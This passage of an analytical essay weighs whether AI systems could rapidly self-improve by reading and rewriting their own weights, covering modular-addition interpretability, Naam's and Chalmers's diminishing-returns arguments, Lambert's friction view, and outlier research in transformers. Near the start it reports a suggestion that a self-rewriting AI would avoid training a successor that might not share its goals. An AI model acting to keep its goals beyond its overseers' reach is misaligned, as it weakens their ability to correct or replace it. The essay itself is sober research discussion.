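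That post describes what might follow if such work succeeded. An AI would work out the algorithms inside its own network, write some of them down as ordinary code and then improve the code without retraining. It could leave other parts of itself as a neural network. The post gives the example of a small transformer that learned modular addition, which works like adding hours on a clock. Researchers reverse-engineered its method and found it very roundabout, though a programmer could do the same job in a few lines of code. The post also suggests that an AI that rewrote itself would avoid having to train a successor that might not share its goals.

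If this happened, the obstacle would be gone, and the same link between comprehension and self-improvement would be a reason to expect rapid gains. The post therefore recommends that laboratories forbid AI systems from examining their own weights.

The scenario depends on several assumptions. The author thinks the shakiest is that the extracted algorithms would run efficiently on available hardware, since graphics processors are already very good at multiplying matrices. A commenter objects more broadly that arithmetic is a special case. Most of what people do well, such as recognising objects or planning, depends on a vast number of learned associations, and writing these out as code would probably save very little. It would also make the system worse at learning more. The author answers that nobody has explored designed algorithms enough to know.

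The commenter's objection seems to apply to much of what language models do. It resembles Lillicrap and Kording's point that no general principle implies that clowns often hold balloons. An AI could find exactly where its weights store that fact and still have no shorter way to store it. So even if an AI completely understood its weights, it might speed up some abilities, such as arithmetic and search, without improving most of the others.

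### Other reasons why progress might stall

Rejecting the argument about comprehension does not establish that self-improvement would continue without limit. The repairs themselves suggest a limit, because several of them have nothing left to do after one application. With $\alpha = 1/2$, SmoothQuant makes the largest activation and the largest weight in each dimension equal. If an AI applied it again with the same sentences, every factor would be

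$$s_j=\sqrt{\frac{\max|X_j|}{\max|W_j|}}=1$$

and nothing would change. QK-Clip likewise leaves a head alone once its largest logit is down to 100. Methods that return a number to its target can keep a process running, but they don't compound. For that, an AI would have to keep finding new things to fix.

Each new improvement may also be harder to find than the last. Naam, in *The Singularity is Further Than it Appears*, supposes by analogy with computing problems that the difficulty of designing an intelligence grows with the square of its level. An AI twice as intelligent as the team that built it could then design one that is about 40% more intelligent than itself, and that one could manage a further 19%. The gains multiply to

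$$2^{1/2}\times 2^{1/4}\times 2^{1/8}\times\dots = 2$$

so intelligence would double once and level off. Nothing in this calculation depends on whether the AI understands its weights.

The result depends heavily on the exponent. If the difficulty grows as the power $p$ of the level, the total gain is $2^{1/(p-1)}$:

| Exponent $p$ | Total gain over the first AI |
|---|---|
| 2 | 2-fold |
| 1.5 | 4-fold |
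| 1.1 | 1,024-fold |
| 1 | No limit |

Naam accepts that a takeoff is possible if the difficulty grows almost in proportion to the level. He uses the square as an illustration, not a measurement, so his calculation shows how progress could stall but gives little reason to believe it will. Chalmers also considers diminishing returns. He thinks the most crucial assumption in the argument for an explosion is that gains in intelligence always bring proportionate gains in the ability to design intelligent systems, which he calls the proportionality thesis.

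In *Lossy self-improvement*, Nathan Lambert applies Allen's complexity brake to building models. He accepts that AI models are already helping to improve themselves, and expects them to take over much of the engineering and then the tuning of settings. But he thinks friction will keep progress closer to linear than exponential. An agent can lower a single test loss, but the best researchers have to make many ideas work together. A lower loss also doesn't guarantee a model that people find more useful. Thousands of copies of similar models will tend to suggest similar ideas, and people still decide how to divide the computing power.

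Lambert's first point is the most relevant to monitoring. An agent that watched attention entropy and maximum logits as well as the loss would have more information, but it would still have to decide which signals matter when they conflict. Lambert compares the current excitement to the AutoML hype during his doctorate, which never changed how he worked. But Interconnects published the essay soon after Karpathy released autoresearch, and agents have since taken on more research work at both Anthropic and OpenAI. That weakens the comparison, though it doesn't address his points about friction.

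### What an explanation is worth

Understanding might speed up progress without being necessary for it, and the no-op account of attention heads is a useful test of this. Dettmers and colleagues worked around outliers without knowing their cause, whereas Bondarenko and colleagues used the no-op account, which explains the cause, to prevent large outliers from forming in BERT. They could work out from the explanation what kind of change to try, which they could not have done from a list of the outliers' sizes and positions.

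The rest of the record makes the explanation look less useful. One of the remedies based on it failed on OPT, and Alibaba's researchers found their best gate mainly by comparing variants. The basic idea was also four years old when the Qualcomm team built its remedies on it, and an explanation saves no time until someone uses it to choose an experiment.

The account suggests, but doesn't prove, that understanding can speed up progress. To test this directly, researchers could give two groups of agents the same outlier problem, tell only one group about no-ops, and count how many experiments each group needs to find a fix.

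The benefit should depend on what an experiment costs. If a fraction $p$ of attempted changes succeed and each attempt costs $c$, a success costs $c/p$ on average. Karpathy's agent kept 20 of about 700 changes, or one in 35. Suppose an explanation raised that to one in five:

| Length of one attempt | Average time per success at 1 in 35 | At 1 in 5 |
|---|---|---|
| 5 minutes | About 3 hours | 25 minutes |
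| 30 days | Nearly 3 years | 5 months |

An agent working on small models can run more trials overnight instead of finding an explanation. It can't do this for the largest models, so it needs either an explanation or small experiments that reliably predict results at full scale, like those of Wortsman and colleagues.

Bondarenko and colleagues also developed the no-op account without needing to comprehend a whole network. They examined a few parts of trained models, including one attention head in BERT, and used what they learned to design new models. An AI could study an earlier model in the same way before training its successor. Partial knowledge of another network's weights would then contribute to automated research, even if the AI never learned to read its own.
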